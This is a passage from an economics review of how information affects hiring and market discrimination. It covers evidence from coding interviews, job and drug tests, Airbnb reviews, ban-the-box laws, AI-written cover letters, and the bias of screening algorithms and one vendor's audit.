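The second experiment is therefore the better evidence. Before rating any code, the students predicted how three imaginary programmers would do on the unit tests. They knew that 82% of users passed, yet their predictions were too low. The predictions were about the same for men and women. The students were not the platform's users, and the researchers questioned them years after the button appeared. However, their backgrounds were similar to the users', and adjusting the sample to match the platform more closely hardly changed the results.

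False beliefs about women's average coding skill therefore probably did not cause most of the interview gap. In an earlier version of the work, *Does Better Information Reduce Gender Discrimination in the Technology Industry?*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2023) took the unchanged gap as a sign that evaluators' beliefs were about right. In the 2024 version, they write that evaluators were too pessimistic about everyone, perhaps more so about men.

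Both versions attribute the gap to biases, possibly unconscious, that personal interaction triggers in evaluators. Amer and colleagues found a larger gap among evaluators who had studied in areas where people more strongly associate science with men (0.15 versus 0.09), though the difference is only marginally significant. The gap was also 0.04 wider when the interview lasted 15 minutes longer because the partner took more time.

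These comparisons are not experiments, and they don't show what evaluators were thinking. Women took no longer to solve the problems, and their ratings for communication were no lower. But on a video call, evaluators also see hesitation, requests for hints and false starts, which don't appear in the finished code. An evaluator who interprets a pause as thinking in a man and as confusion in a woman is misreading a signal, and the theory of Escudé and colleagues rules out such misreading.

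### Why extra scores helped in some settings

The studies disagree partly because they began with different gender gaps. In the experiments by Feld and Avery, a woman's name was enough to lower her rating, and evaluators had only a short profile or a few written answers to judge by, so a score could replace some of their guesswork. On the video platform, names did not seem to cause the gap, so there was less guesswork about gender for a score to replace.

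Names may also have mattered in some experiments and not in others because some evaluators could see more than others. Feld's employers never saw any code, while Amer's students did and so had less need to guess from a name. The students' predictions about imaginary programmers suggest that they did not think less of women, but even if they had, seeing the code might have kept that belief from showing in their evaluations.

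The 2023 version reports that students gave lower ratings to coders who were neither white nor East Asian than to others with equally good test results, and that showing first names widened this gap. The researchers think ordinary prejudice or beliefs about groups may be responsible.

The questions also differed. Feld's employers had to predict a test score, and their bonus depended on being right. Users of the video platform gave an opinion about someone they had just met, which could not be checked against a correct answer, so an evaluator could accept that a woman's code had passed every test and still rate its quality lower.

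The results differ less than they appear to. Feld's scores narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, Avery's by about 0.1, and Amer's not at all, but a narrowing of a little under 0.1 is within the margin of error of each estimate. A narrowing of that size would have closed most of the gap on the video platform, where the researchers saw no improvement.

### Pay, jobs and later beliefs

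None of the experiments measured whether the scores changed what anyone earned. Feld's employers guessed test scores, and Amer's users rated practice interviews. Avery's ratings helped choose candidates for real job offers, but the researchers did not compare the wages of candidates rated with AI scores to those of candidates rated without them. Amer's salary data relate pay to test results, not to ratings.

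None of the evaluators assigned people to different jobs either. These experiments therefore test the setting where better information is most likely to narrow a gap, and they can't detect any widening that comes from reassigning workers.

These experiments also provide little evidence on whether the mistaken beliefs changed. In Avery's experiment, some evaluators who had seen the AI scores still said afterwards that men were better at web development, even though they had rated women and men almost equally. The question was about the whole population, so they may have been right. But their answers show that a score can change how people rate candidates without changing their beliefs about the groups.

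The same evaluators might rate women lower again if they judged applicants for the next vacancy without scores. None of the researchers tested this by asking evaluators to judge more applicants months later.

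## What happened when employers gained or lost a source of information

Companies and governments have sometimes changed what employers can see about applicants, and economists have studied the effects on hiring, wages or prices. In theory, the effects depend on what employers believed about a group beforehand. If they underestimated the group, a new signal should raise its average pay or its share of the jobs, and losing a signal should do the reverse. If they were right about the group, a new signal should change which of its members get jobs much more than how many do. If they overestimated the group, a new signal could hurt it, unless better task assignment offsets the loss.

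### A personality test at 1,363 stores

In June 1999, an American retail chain began to replace its paper application forms with computer kiosks. Applicants at a kiosk took a 100-item personality test, and the store manager received a color-coded score: green for the top half, yellow for the next quarter and red for the lowest quarter. Managers still interviewed people and made the decisions, but the firm strongly discouraged them from hiring applicants marked red, and they almost never hired one.

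The testing kiosks reached all 1,363 stores within a year. Autor and Scarborough's *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004; final version published in 2008 as *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*) used the staggered schedule to compare stores that had the test with stores still waiting for it. The study covered 33,924 people hired for jobs such as checkout and stocking. Most of these jobs paid the minimum wage, so employers' beliefs could affect who was hired but had little room to affect pay.

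Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and 28% of them were marked red, compared with 21% of white applicants. Even so, the estimated change in each group's share of hires was less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The test improved selection. New hires stayed about 22 days (12%) longer. The gain was 23 days for both Black and white workers and 13 days for Hispanic workers, though that difference could also be chance.

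The bell-curve model explains how a group can score lower on a test without losing jobs. In that model, a test changes employers' average estimate of a group only if their belief about the group's mean was wrong, so a low average score lowers the estimate only if employers had expected a higher score.

Autor and Scarborough checked this explanation by simulating the hiring process with 189,067 later applications. They assumed first that managers' interviews had been fair to Black applicants, then too harsh, then too generous. The table shows the results when the test is fair and white applicants stay longer on average.

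| Interviews before the test | Gain in tenure, Black hires minus white hires | Effect on Black hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | +1.3 days | Small rise |
| Too harsh | −0.7 days | White lead in share of hires shrinks by 4.1 points |
| Too generous | +6.3 days | Small fall |
| What actually happened | 0 days | No detectable change |

Only the first case fits the data well. Autor and Scarborough conclude that both the interviews and the test were unbiased, which means managers judged Black applicants accurately on average.

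That conclusion depends on treating time in the job as a measure of skill. Before the test was introduced, Black hires left 45 days sooner than white hires, or about 26 days sooner after accounting for differences between stores. If supervisors treated Black workers worse, some may have left for that reason, and managers who expected them to leave would have been right about how long they stayed but wrong about their skill. Autor and Scarborough accept that if their measure is biased, they have shown only that the test was no more biased than the interviews.

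The researchers also had no record of who applied before the kiosks arrived, so they had to assume that the mix of applicants stayed the same. But the kiosks asked for a Social Security number and permission for a criminal background check, which may have discouraged some people from applying. In addition, the simulated managers misjudged Black applicants by as much as the whole gap in test scores. A smaller mistake would have produced a smaller change in hiring, which would be harder to detect.

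### Drug tests and beliefs about drug use

Employers' beliefs about drug use were probably further from the truth. Between 1990 and 2006, 13% of white people and 12% of Black people in the American national survey on drug use reported using drugs in the past month. Yet in a 1989 survey, 95% of respondents described the typical drug user as Black. In *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, Wozniak (2014) argues that drug testing therefore allowed Black applicants who did not use drugs to prove it.

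An example with an invented belief shows how a drug test can raise employers' estimates of a group they misjudge. Suppose 12% of each group use drugs, but employers think 30% of Black applicants do. Every non-user passes the test, but so do half of users. Before the test, employers put the chance that an applicant is drug-free at 88% for white applicants and 70% for Black applicants. For those who pass, the estimates rise to 94% and 82%. Employers expected 85% of Black applicants to pass, but 94% do. As a result, the average estimate for all Black applicants, counting those who fail as 0%, rises from 70% to 77%. The average for white applicants stays at 88%.

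The share of US workplaces with at least 50 employees that tested for drugs rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. Some states encouraged testing, for example by cutting insurance costs or limiting legal liability for firms that tested, and others restricted it. Wozniak used national survey data on workers from 1980 to 2010 to compare 14 states that encouraged testing and seven that restricted it with the rest of the country. The data do not show which employers tested, so Wozniak looked at large firms and at industries in which testing became common, such as manufacturing and transportation.

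After a state encouraged testing, the share of Black men without any college education who worked in high-testing industries rose by about 10% relative to similar men in states without such a law, and their wages rose by about 3%. Compared with states that restricted testing, the differences were roughly 30% and 13%. Overall employment of Black men did not change, so the laws seem to have moved workers into different jobs. Black workers' wage gains came mostly from moving to larger firms and better-paying industries.

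Other groups lost some of these jobs. Women's employment in large firms and in industries where testing was common fell by about 1.5 percentage points in the states that encouraged testing. Wozniak suggests that, without tests, employers had been hiring white women in place of Black workers.

The main weakness of these results is that states that encouraged testing may have differed in other ways that affected Black workers. Many were in the South, and the laws arrived during and after the crack epidemic. To check the result for industries, Wozniak assigned the laws to states at random 1,000 times, and the real difference between the two kinds of state was larger than almost all of the random ones. But when Wozniak used only data from 1990 onwards, the results for industries and wages were no longer statistically significant, and the improvement in health and pension coverage disappeared.

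The increase in Black employment does not prove that employers were mistaken about Black drug use. They may have known the true rate for both groups but found it easier to tell which white applicants were drug-free, perhaps through personal contacts. A test would then help Black non-users without correcting any belief about the group. Wozniak could not separate the two explanations, but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss mistaken beliefs. Black workers were already more likely than white workers to work in the high-testing industries, so employers there should have had plenty of information about them.

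### Reviews on Airbnb

*Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?* (Laouénan and Rathelot, 2022) comes closer to separating mistaken beliefs from accurate ones. It studies hosts on Airbnb, the short-term rental website, in 19 cities in Europe and North America. Guests know little about a new listing and learn more as reviews accumulate. The study compares Black hosts in North America, identified from profile photographs, and hosts with Arabic or Muslim first names with most other hosts.

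One study found that minority hosts on an online vacation rental marketplace charged 3.2% less than other hosts for similar properties in the same neighborhood. An earlier version, *Ethnic Discrimination on an Online Marketplace of Vacation Rentals* (2017), shows how the gap varied with the number of reviews.

| Number of reviews | Price gap for minority hosts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| 1–4 | 3.0% |
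| 5–19 | 2.4% |
| 20–49 | 1.2% (not statistically significant) |
| 50 or more | 1.1% (not statistically significant) |

The researchers' model of how guests judge a listing works like the bell-curve model of hiring. If K is the number of reviews:

expected quality = (K × average rating + ρ × believed group mean) / (K + ρ)

The estimated value of ρ is about 9, so guests give equal weight to a host's reviews and to their belief about the host's group once the host has nine reviews. After 50 reviews, the belief gets about 15% of the weight.

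Among equally good listings, the price gap would shrink with reviews even if guests were right that minority hosts' listings were worse on average. To find out whether guests were wrong, Laouénan and Rathelot also tracked prices without adjusting for ratings. If guests' low expectations were accurate, minority hosts would on average get the low ratings guests expected, and the overall gap would not shrink. It did shrink, so minority hosts' reviews must have been better than guests expected. The same reasoning applies to the decomposition of average pay, where better information corrects a mistaken belief only through results that employers failed to predict.

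The published study attributes 2.5 points of the price gap to guests' mistaken beliefs. The 2017 version attributed about half as much to mistaken beliefs, and the rest to real differences in quality. Both versions conclude that guests underestimated minority hosts, but the size of the mistake is uncertain.

Selection does not seem to explain the result. The researchers followed the same listings over time, and the online appendix to *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?* reports that minority hosts were no more likely than others to leave the site, after accounting for differences between listings. A harder problem is that guests may give better ratings to cheap rentals, while the model assumes that ratings depend only on quality. Minority hosts who charged less would then get reviews that overstated their listings' quality, and their prices could rise even if guests had judged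 that quality correctly from the start. Hosts also choose their own prices, so some minority hosts may have started too low and then learned what guests would pay.

*Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* reports four randomized experiments in which researchers sent 1,801 Airbnb hosts booking requests from fictitious guests. Hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African American–sounding names than guests with white-sounding names. One positive review significantly reduced the difference. Hosts had little reason to believe guests who described themselves as tidy and friendly, since any guest could say so, and these descriptions left the difference about as large.

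### Taking criminal records off the application form

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hope the laws will help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. But employers who can't see whether an applicant has a record may guess based on race.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) studied laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, varying whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about records called back 63% more applicants without a conviction than with one. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers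 got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, white applicants got 43% more.

A rough calculation shows what employers would have to believe to react this strongly. Applicants with a clean record got 63% more callbacks, so a conviction reduced an applicant's chance of a callback by about 39%. When employers removed the question, Black applicants' callbacks fell by about 25% relative to white applicants'. If employers assumed that no white applicant had a conviction, and reduced callbacks to Black applicants in proportion to the share they thought had one, they would have to believe that about 65% of Black applicants did. Shannon and colleagues (2017) estimated that 33% of Black men in the United States had a felony conviction in 2010. Agan and Starr also conclude that employers probably exaggerated the real difference between the races.

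The calculation may overstate how mistaken employers were. If employers call only the few applicants they like best, even a modest and accurate difference in how suspicious they are of applicants of different races could push many Black applicants below the cut-off. The study also measured callbacks rather than hires and covered only two places.

Evidence on how ban-the-box laws affect employment is mixed. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Burton and Wasser (2024), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The result held in the smaller of two surveys, but they found no clear effect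 in the larger one. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws helped people with convictions get government jobs, and found no sign of harm to young, less-educated minority men.

These studies do not necessarily contradict Agan and Starr, because many of the laws covered only public employers, and a man who gets fewer callbacks may still find a job elsewhere. The main weakness of all the comparisons between places is that cities and states that adopted the laws may have had different job markets from those that did not.

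Autor and Scarborough cite a 2006 study by Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, which found that employers who ran criminal background checks were more likely to hire minority workers. This is consistent with the callback experiment, but these employers chose to run the checks, so they may have differed from other employers in other ways.

If employers had correctly judged the share of Black applicants with records and responded in proportion, removing the question about criminal records would have shifted callbacks from Black men without records to Black men with them, and total callbacks to Black men would have changed little. A fall in the total suggests that employers had overestimated the share with records, even though Black applicants really were more likely to have them.

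### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Generative AI can also remove a signal without any change in the law. Writing a tailored cover letter used to take time, and workers who were good at the job and wanted it had more reason to spend that time. Now applicants can produce one in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where clients post small coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal matched the job description, and the site's click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on the proposal. The data also show which freelancers used an AI writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

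Before freelancers began to use language models widely, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised the chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut did, in a sample where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to clients because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models became common, clients' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the job would be completed. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

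Comparing the market before and after language models cannot isolate the effect of losing the signal, since language models may also have changed the jobs clients posted and how well freelancers did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the earlier market. In it, each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. That effort is easier for able freelancers. The quality of the proposal depends on effort and chance, and clients choose among freelancers based on price, proposal and visible characteristics such as past ratings.

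The researchers estimated this model in three steps. They first measured how often clients hired freelancers at each combination of price and effort. Next, they assumed that freelancers knew these chances and chose the combination that was best for them. This let the researchers infer each freelancer's ability and cost from that choice. Finally, they calculated how much clients learned about ability from a proposal and how much clients would pay for ability.

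Clients valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52. The correlation between a proposal's tailoring and the freelancer's ability was 0.55, while ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Without the proposals, a client would therefore know very little about a freelancer's ability.

Finally, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market with proposals that contained no information.

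| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of posted jobs that are filled | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit from the market | −4% |
| Clients' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |

The most able freelancers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs. When clients cannot recognize ability, they choose mainly by price, and able freelancers cannot afford to bid as low. Clients lose almost nothing because lower prices make up for hiring less able people.

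The simulation removes proposals completely and puts nothing in their place, but in practice clients might turn to coding tests, interviews or trial tasks. The results also come from small, one-off jobs, whereas a firm hiring a permanent employee usually has more information than a short proposal.

Galdin and Silbert's main results compare freelancers by ability, not by gender, ethnicity or country, so they do not show whether the change affected some groups more than others. The theory predicts that groups whose ability clients underestimate would lose from it. In the bell-curve model, if the correlation between signal and ability is 0.55, clients put a weight of about 0.3 on the proposal and 0.7 on what they believe the group's mean to be. If they underestimated a group's mean by half a standard deviation, they would undervalue its average member by $18 with informative proposals and by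 $26 without them.

The prediction assumes that clients read the proposals correctly. Some able programmers may have written weak proposals because English was not their first language. If clients took weak writing as a sign of poor programming, they would have undervalued these freelancers, and AI writing tools could help the freelancers by removing that disadvantage. The effect on a group therefore depends on whether clients had misjudged it more because of their general beliefs or because of the proposals.

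### When a new signal helps an underestimated group

A new signal helps an underestimated group when its members do better on it than employers expected, even if they do worse on it than other groups. Black men are more likely than white men to have a felony conviction, but giving employers access to criminal records seems to have raised callbacks for Black men, because employers without that information overestimated how likely they were to have a conviction. The retailer's personality test did not have this effect, probably because managers already expected the differences it measured.

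American regulators instead compare groups' results with one another. Under the "four-fifths rule", they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer that hires on managers' impressions selects 10% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants, then adopts a test and selects 10% and 7%. The selection rate for Black applicants has risen by 40%, but the employer still fails the rule. The rule can show that a gap exists, but not whether the test narrowed or widened it.

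The signal must also be about the quality that employers misjudge, and employers must trust it. A drug test could correct an exaggerated belief about drug use, but it would do little for a group that employers wrongly thought was bad at mathematics. On Airbnb, a review from an earlier host reduced discrimination, but positive things guests wrote about themselves did not.

A useful signal about applicants may not create more jobs. In Wozniak's study, Black men moved into better jobs, but their overall employment did not rise, and women did worse in the same industries. If employers had previously favored women because they overestimated drug use among Black applicants, the change corrected a mistake, but some women still missed out on jobs as a result.

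The evidence for mistaken beliefs in these studies is mostly indirect. Researchers usually inferred employers' beliefs from their reactions to the new information, then used those beliefs to explain the reactions. Wozniak cites an earlier survey of hiring managers, which documented a belief that Black applicants were more likely to fail a drug test, but the employment data did not record what each worker's employer believed. An employer introducing a test could provide better evidence by asking managers beforehand what share of each group they expect to pass, then comparing their answers with the results.

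## Screening algorithms in real hiring

Managers at the retailer that used the personality test still interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, but many employers now let software reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. This software can contain numbers that have the same effect as an employer's prior belief about a group. To apply the theory to these tools, we need to find where in the process a mistaken belief could enter.

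### Whose belief counts

In the earlier example with groups A and B, half of each group are high types, but employers believe that only 30% of group B are. If the 80% test is now software, a recruiter who reads each result before deciding will still combine it with their own belief about the applicant's group. They will estimate that an A applicant who passes has an 80% chance of being a high type, and that a B applicant who passes has a 63% chance.

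Other firms set a cut-off and let the software apply it to everyone. A belief about group B then affects no individual decision, and equally skilled groups pass at the same rate. But the person who chose the cut-off still had some belief about the applicants as a whole. Suppose a firm interviews only people with at least a 65% chance of being high types, and believes 30% of its applicants are high types. It concludes that even those who pass have less than a 65% chance, so it interviews nobody. If it knew the true share was 50%, it would interview everyone who passed.

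Screening software can also have a belief about groups built into it. A test result is only evidence, but many tools report a probability of success, which is a posterior belief because it combines the evidence about an applicant with the success rates in the tool's training data. If only 30% of the B workers in those data count as successes, a tool that uses group membership, or something closely related to it, will assign a 63% probability of success to a B applicant who passes. A recruiter who mistakes this score for raw evidence may then apply the same belief again. Multiplying the tool's odds of 24 to 14 by prior odds of 30 to 70 gives the applicant a 42% chance, when the correct figure is 80%.

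### How a model learns a mistaken belief

To train a screening algorithm, a developer needs examples of good and bad applicants, but a firm learns how good an applicant is only if it interviews or hires them. *Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, describes two common ways around this problem. Some developers train a model to predict which applicants recruiters chose to interview. Others train it to predict who was good enough to hire, but count everyone recruiters turned down as a failure.

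Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the firm would hire half of each group if it interviewed them all. Its recruiters think group B's applicants are weaker, so they interview 40 people from group A and 10 from group B, chosen at random within each group. The firm hires half of the interviewees from each group.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recruiters interviewed the applicant | 40% | 10% |
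| Whether the firm hired the applicant, with all others as failures | 20% | 5% |
| Whether the firm hired the applicant, among interviewees only | 50% | 50% |

The first two methods turn the recruiters' belief into data. The third gives the right answer here, but only because the recruiters chose at random. If they instead interviewed only the best five of 50 theater majors, a model trained on those five would overrate the other 45. A model can therefore overestimate a group that recruiters treated harshly.

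With any of these methods, a model learns little about people whom recruiters never interview. In a 2020 paper on résumé screening, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, the economist Bo Cowgill pointed out that a model can therefore learn more from inconsistent recruiters. If recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, a model trained on their records will repeat the mistake, but if some of these applicants get through, the model can learn from how they did. Cowgill also ran one of the first field experiments on such a model, at a firm hiring for white-collar jobs. The candidates it selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than those the recruiters selected, and they were more productive once hired.

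### An algorithm that takes chances on people

Li, Raymond and Bergman studied a Fortune 500 company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Its recruiters reject 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and one interviewee in ten takes a job there. The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019.

The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms, one that only predicts and one that also gives a bonus for uncertainty. Both work in rounds:

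1. Start with the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Use their education, work history, race, gender and other details to estimate how likely the firm is to hire an applicant if it interviews them.
2. Apply the estimate to the next 100 applicants.
3. Rank them. The predict-only algorithm ranks people by the estimate alone. The other algorithm first adds a bonus, which is larger for people who are unlike those in the training data.
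4. Select people from the top of the ranking, keeping to the number that the recruiters actually interviewed over the same period.
5. Add to the training data the results for those whom the recruiters had also interviewed (the firm has no results for the others), estimate again and move on to the next round.

The second algorithm's score is:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

Here B measures how unusual the applicant is. The general formula covers all characteristics at once, but for someone with a single yes-or-no characteristic it reduces to:

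B = √[(1 − s) / (n × s)]

In this formula, n is the number of people in the training data and s is the share of them who have the characteristic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees were military veterans. The bonus is then 27 percentage points for a veteran and about 1 point for anyone else. A veteran with an estimated 10% chance of being hired scores 37% and ranks above a non-veteran with an estimated 30% chance. After the firm has interviewed another 150 veterans, their bonus falls to 13 points. If those interviews went badly, veterans' estimated chance of being hired falls too, and the algorithm selects fewer of them.

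Statisticians call this rule an upper confidence bound because it scores people at the optimistic end of the plausible range. It counters the trap in which employers who think badly of a group stop hiring from it and so never learn they were wrong.

| People selected for interview | Recruiters | Predict-only algorithm | Algorithm with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
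| Asian | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people whom the firm was about three times as likely to hire. The predict-only algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates, and the one with the bonus more than doubled it. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, so their share of the second algorithm's selections was nearly twice their share of applicants.

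The predict-only algorithm had very little evidence about Black and Hispanic applicants. The firm hired only about 300 people during the training years, and Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 5% of hires over the whole period, which suggests 15 people at most. A low estimate based on so few hires might be correct, or it might be a mistake that the algorithm could not detect. The bonus is a way to get more evidence. If interviews had kept showing that the algorithm with the bonus was too optimistic about these applicants, their share of those selected should have fallen over the following 16 months. It did not, but the algorithm could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed.

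Li, Raymond and Bergman conclude that recruiters often passed over stronger candidates for weaker ones of the same race or ethnicity. The recruiters' main error therefore seems to have been misreading signals about individuals, rather than misjudging groups. Escudé and colleagues rule out this kind of error by assumption.

A quota worked less well than the bonus. The researchers tried a version of the predict-only algorithm whose selections had to match the racial mix of each group of 100 applicants. It usually selected one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, however many strong ones had applied. The firm would have hired only about 10% of the people this version selected, no better than the recruiters' rate.

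### Judging people nobody interviewed

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because the recruiters had rejected many of the people the algorithms selected. The researchers checked these estimates in three ways.

First, they looked only at people the firm had interviewed. They built a model that imitated the recruiters' choices and compared its top-ranked applicants with those of each algorithm. Among applicants in the top quarter of one ranking but not the other, the firm hired 7% of those ranked highly by the recruiter model and 18% of those ranked highly by the predict-only algorithm. The figure for the algorithm with the bonus was 20%. This comparison understates recruiters' skill if they are mainly good at rejecting unsuitable candidates before the interview.

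The main estimates come from reweighting. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 people, 80 with one kind of résumé and 20 with another. Recruiters had interviewed eight of the 80, of whom the firm hired two, and ten of the 20, of whom it hired five. The hiring rate among these 18 interviewees is 39%, but it gives too much weight to the second kind of résumé. Reweighting counts each interviewee of the first kind as ten people and each of the second kind as two, so the estimated hiring rate for the 100 is (2 × 10 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 30%.

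This works only if recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. They had little extra information, because they never met the applicants at this stage and the firm's software put every application into a standard form. They could see, for example, that someone had attended the University of Michigan, while the data recorded only the university's type and rank.

The third check relied on the firm assigning applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters sent far more people to interview than others. If recruiters had useful hidden information, the strict ones should have sent stronger candidates, but the firm did not hire a larger share of their candidates. Among people who got an interview only because they had drawn a generous recruiter, the firm hired 8.5% of those whom the bonus algorithm scored in the top half and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. That difference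 is small and could be due to chance, and both rates are far below 27%. The top half is a much weaker group than the few applicants the algorithm would have selected, but this check still supports the direction of the estimated gain much more than its size.

In all three checks, a good candidate is someone who impressed the firm's own interviewers and accepted the job. If those interviewers underestimated a group, the algorithms learned from their underestimates too. Performance ratings exist for only 180 hires. Among them, those whom recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating, while higher algorithm scores were weakly related to better ratings. The sample is too small to be conclusive.

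### One vendor's recommendations

The pymetrics data cover far more employers but do not record whom they hired. Bommasani and colleagues could see which applicants the vendor's game-based models recommended to 156 employers for 1,746 positions. They used these recommendations to measure adverse impact, a legal term for when a selection procedure rejects one group much more often than another, whether or not anyone intends it.

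They used the four-fifths rule together with a test for chance. A position fails if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is also statistically significant. The test statistic is:

z = (difference in selection rates) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.8, so the position fails. If it recommends 18 of 30 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is the same, but z is only 1.5, so the difference isn't significant.

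The vendor's pooled recommendations show no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But pooling can hide large differences in opposite directions. Suppose the vendor also screens for a warehouse job and recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. Across that job and the position in the last example, it recommends 55% of each group, although both jobs fail the rule.

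American guidelines call for assessing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for every position where at least 30 people had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
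| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The first row corrects for the positions that would be flagged by chance when hundreds are tested. Without this correction, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The corrected figure for white applicants was 0.5%. In the positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants, equal treatment would have meant recommending another 29 of every 100 Black applicants.

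These figures are not a count of legal violations, because many applicants and jobs were outside the United States, and an American employer may lawfully use a test with adverse impact if the job requires it. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the real number of people affected is probably higher.

Stanford HAI overstates the evidence when it says that such tools "increase racial bias", because the study did not compare the models with human screeners of the same applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that they had no causal evidence. Bana guesses that some behavior in the games is related to race. One game measures appetite for risk, and people who have known poverty may play it differently. The models also learn from each client's current employees, who may not be diverse.

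### The vendor's response

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The vendor had previously published an analysis that pooled all positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. According to *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' bias audit summary for applicants, an outside firm audits the tool every year to comply with a New York City law on hiring algorithms. The city's official example of such an audit appears to merge data from different employers, as the vendor's analysis did.

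Pymetrics also tries to remove adverse impact from each model during training. In a study the company funded, outside researchers confirmed this for seven models. A model can pass the vendor's test for adverse impact and still fail in use if the applicants for a particular job differ from the people the vendor tested it on.

### Why unequal selection does not prove a false belief

Suppose half of group A and 30% of group B are high types, and a firm selects everyone who passes a test that classifies 80% of each type correctly. Half of group A will pass, compared with 38% of group B (24 high types and 14 low types out of every 100 people). Group B's pass rate is 0.76 times group A's, so the test fails the four-fifths rule even though it is equally accurate for both groups and nobody has a false belief.

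Now suppose that half of each group are high types, and the test passes 80% of group A's high types but only 64% of group B's. It still passes 20% of the low types in each group. Then 50% of group A and 42% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.84. The test satisfies the rule, even though high types from group B are less likely to pass than high types from group A.

The disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found might reflect real differences between the applicants, a tool that works less well for some groups, or a tool that measures something irrelevant to the job. Any of these can occur without a misperception in the sense that Escudé and colleagues use. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell them apart because they did not know how skilled the rejected applicants were.

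### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also found that some people were not recommended to any employer they tried. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. For a rough comparison, about 3% would have received none if each model had rejected 42% of applicants and its decisions had been unrelated to the others'. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendations. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

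The results are related because the vendor reuses the data. An applicant plays the games once, and the vendor uses that gameplay data in every model it runs on the applicant for the next 330 days. The vendor also used 42 of its models for more than one company.

Some repeated rejection is natural, because firms often need the same skills. Suppose four firms need the same skill, half of applicants have it, and each firm runs its own 80% accurate test with unrelated errors. About 21% of applicants will fail all four tests, compared with 6% if each applicant's four results were unrelated. Nearly all the applicants who fail every test will lack the skill, because only one in 625 applicants who have it will fail all four. If all four firms use one shared result, half of all applicants fail everywhere, including one in five of those with the skill. The main drawback of sharing a tool is that one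 mistake about a person can lead every firm to reject them.

The researchers' comparison was a correspondence study that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were no more likely to be rejected everywhere than chance would predict. This seems to show that rejections are unrelated when employers screen separately, but the applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same applicants to fail repeatedly.

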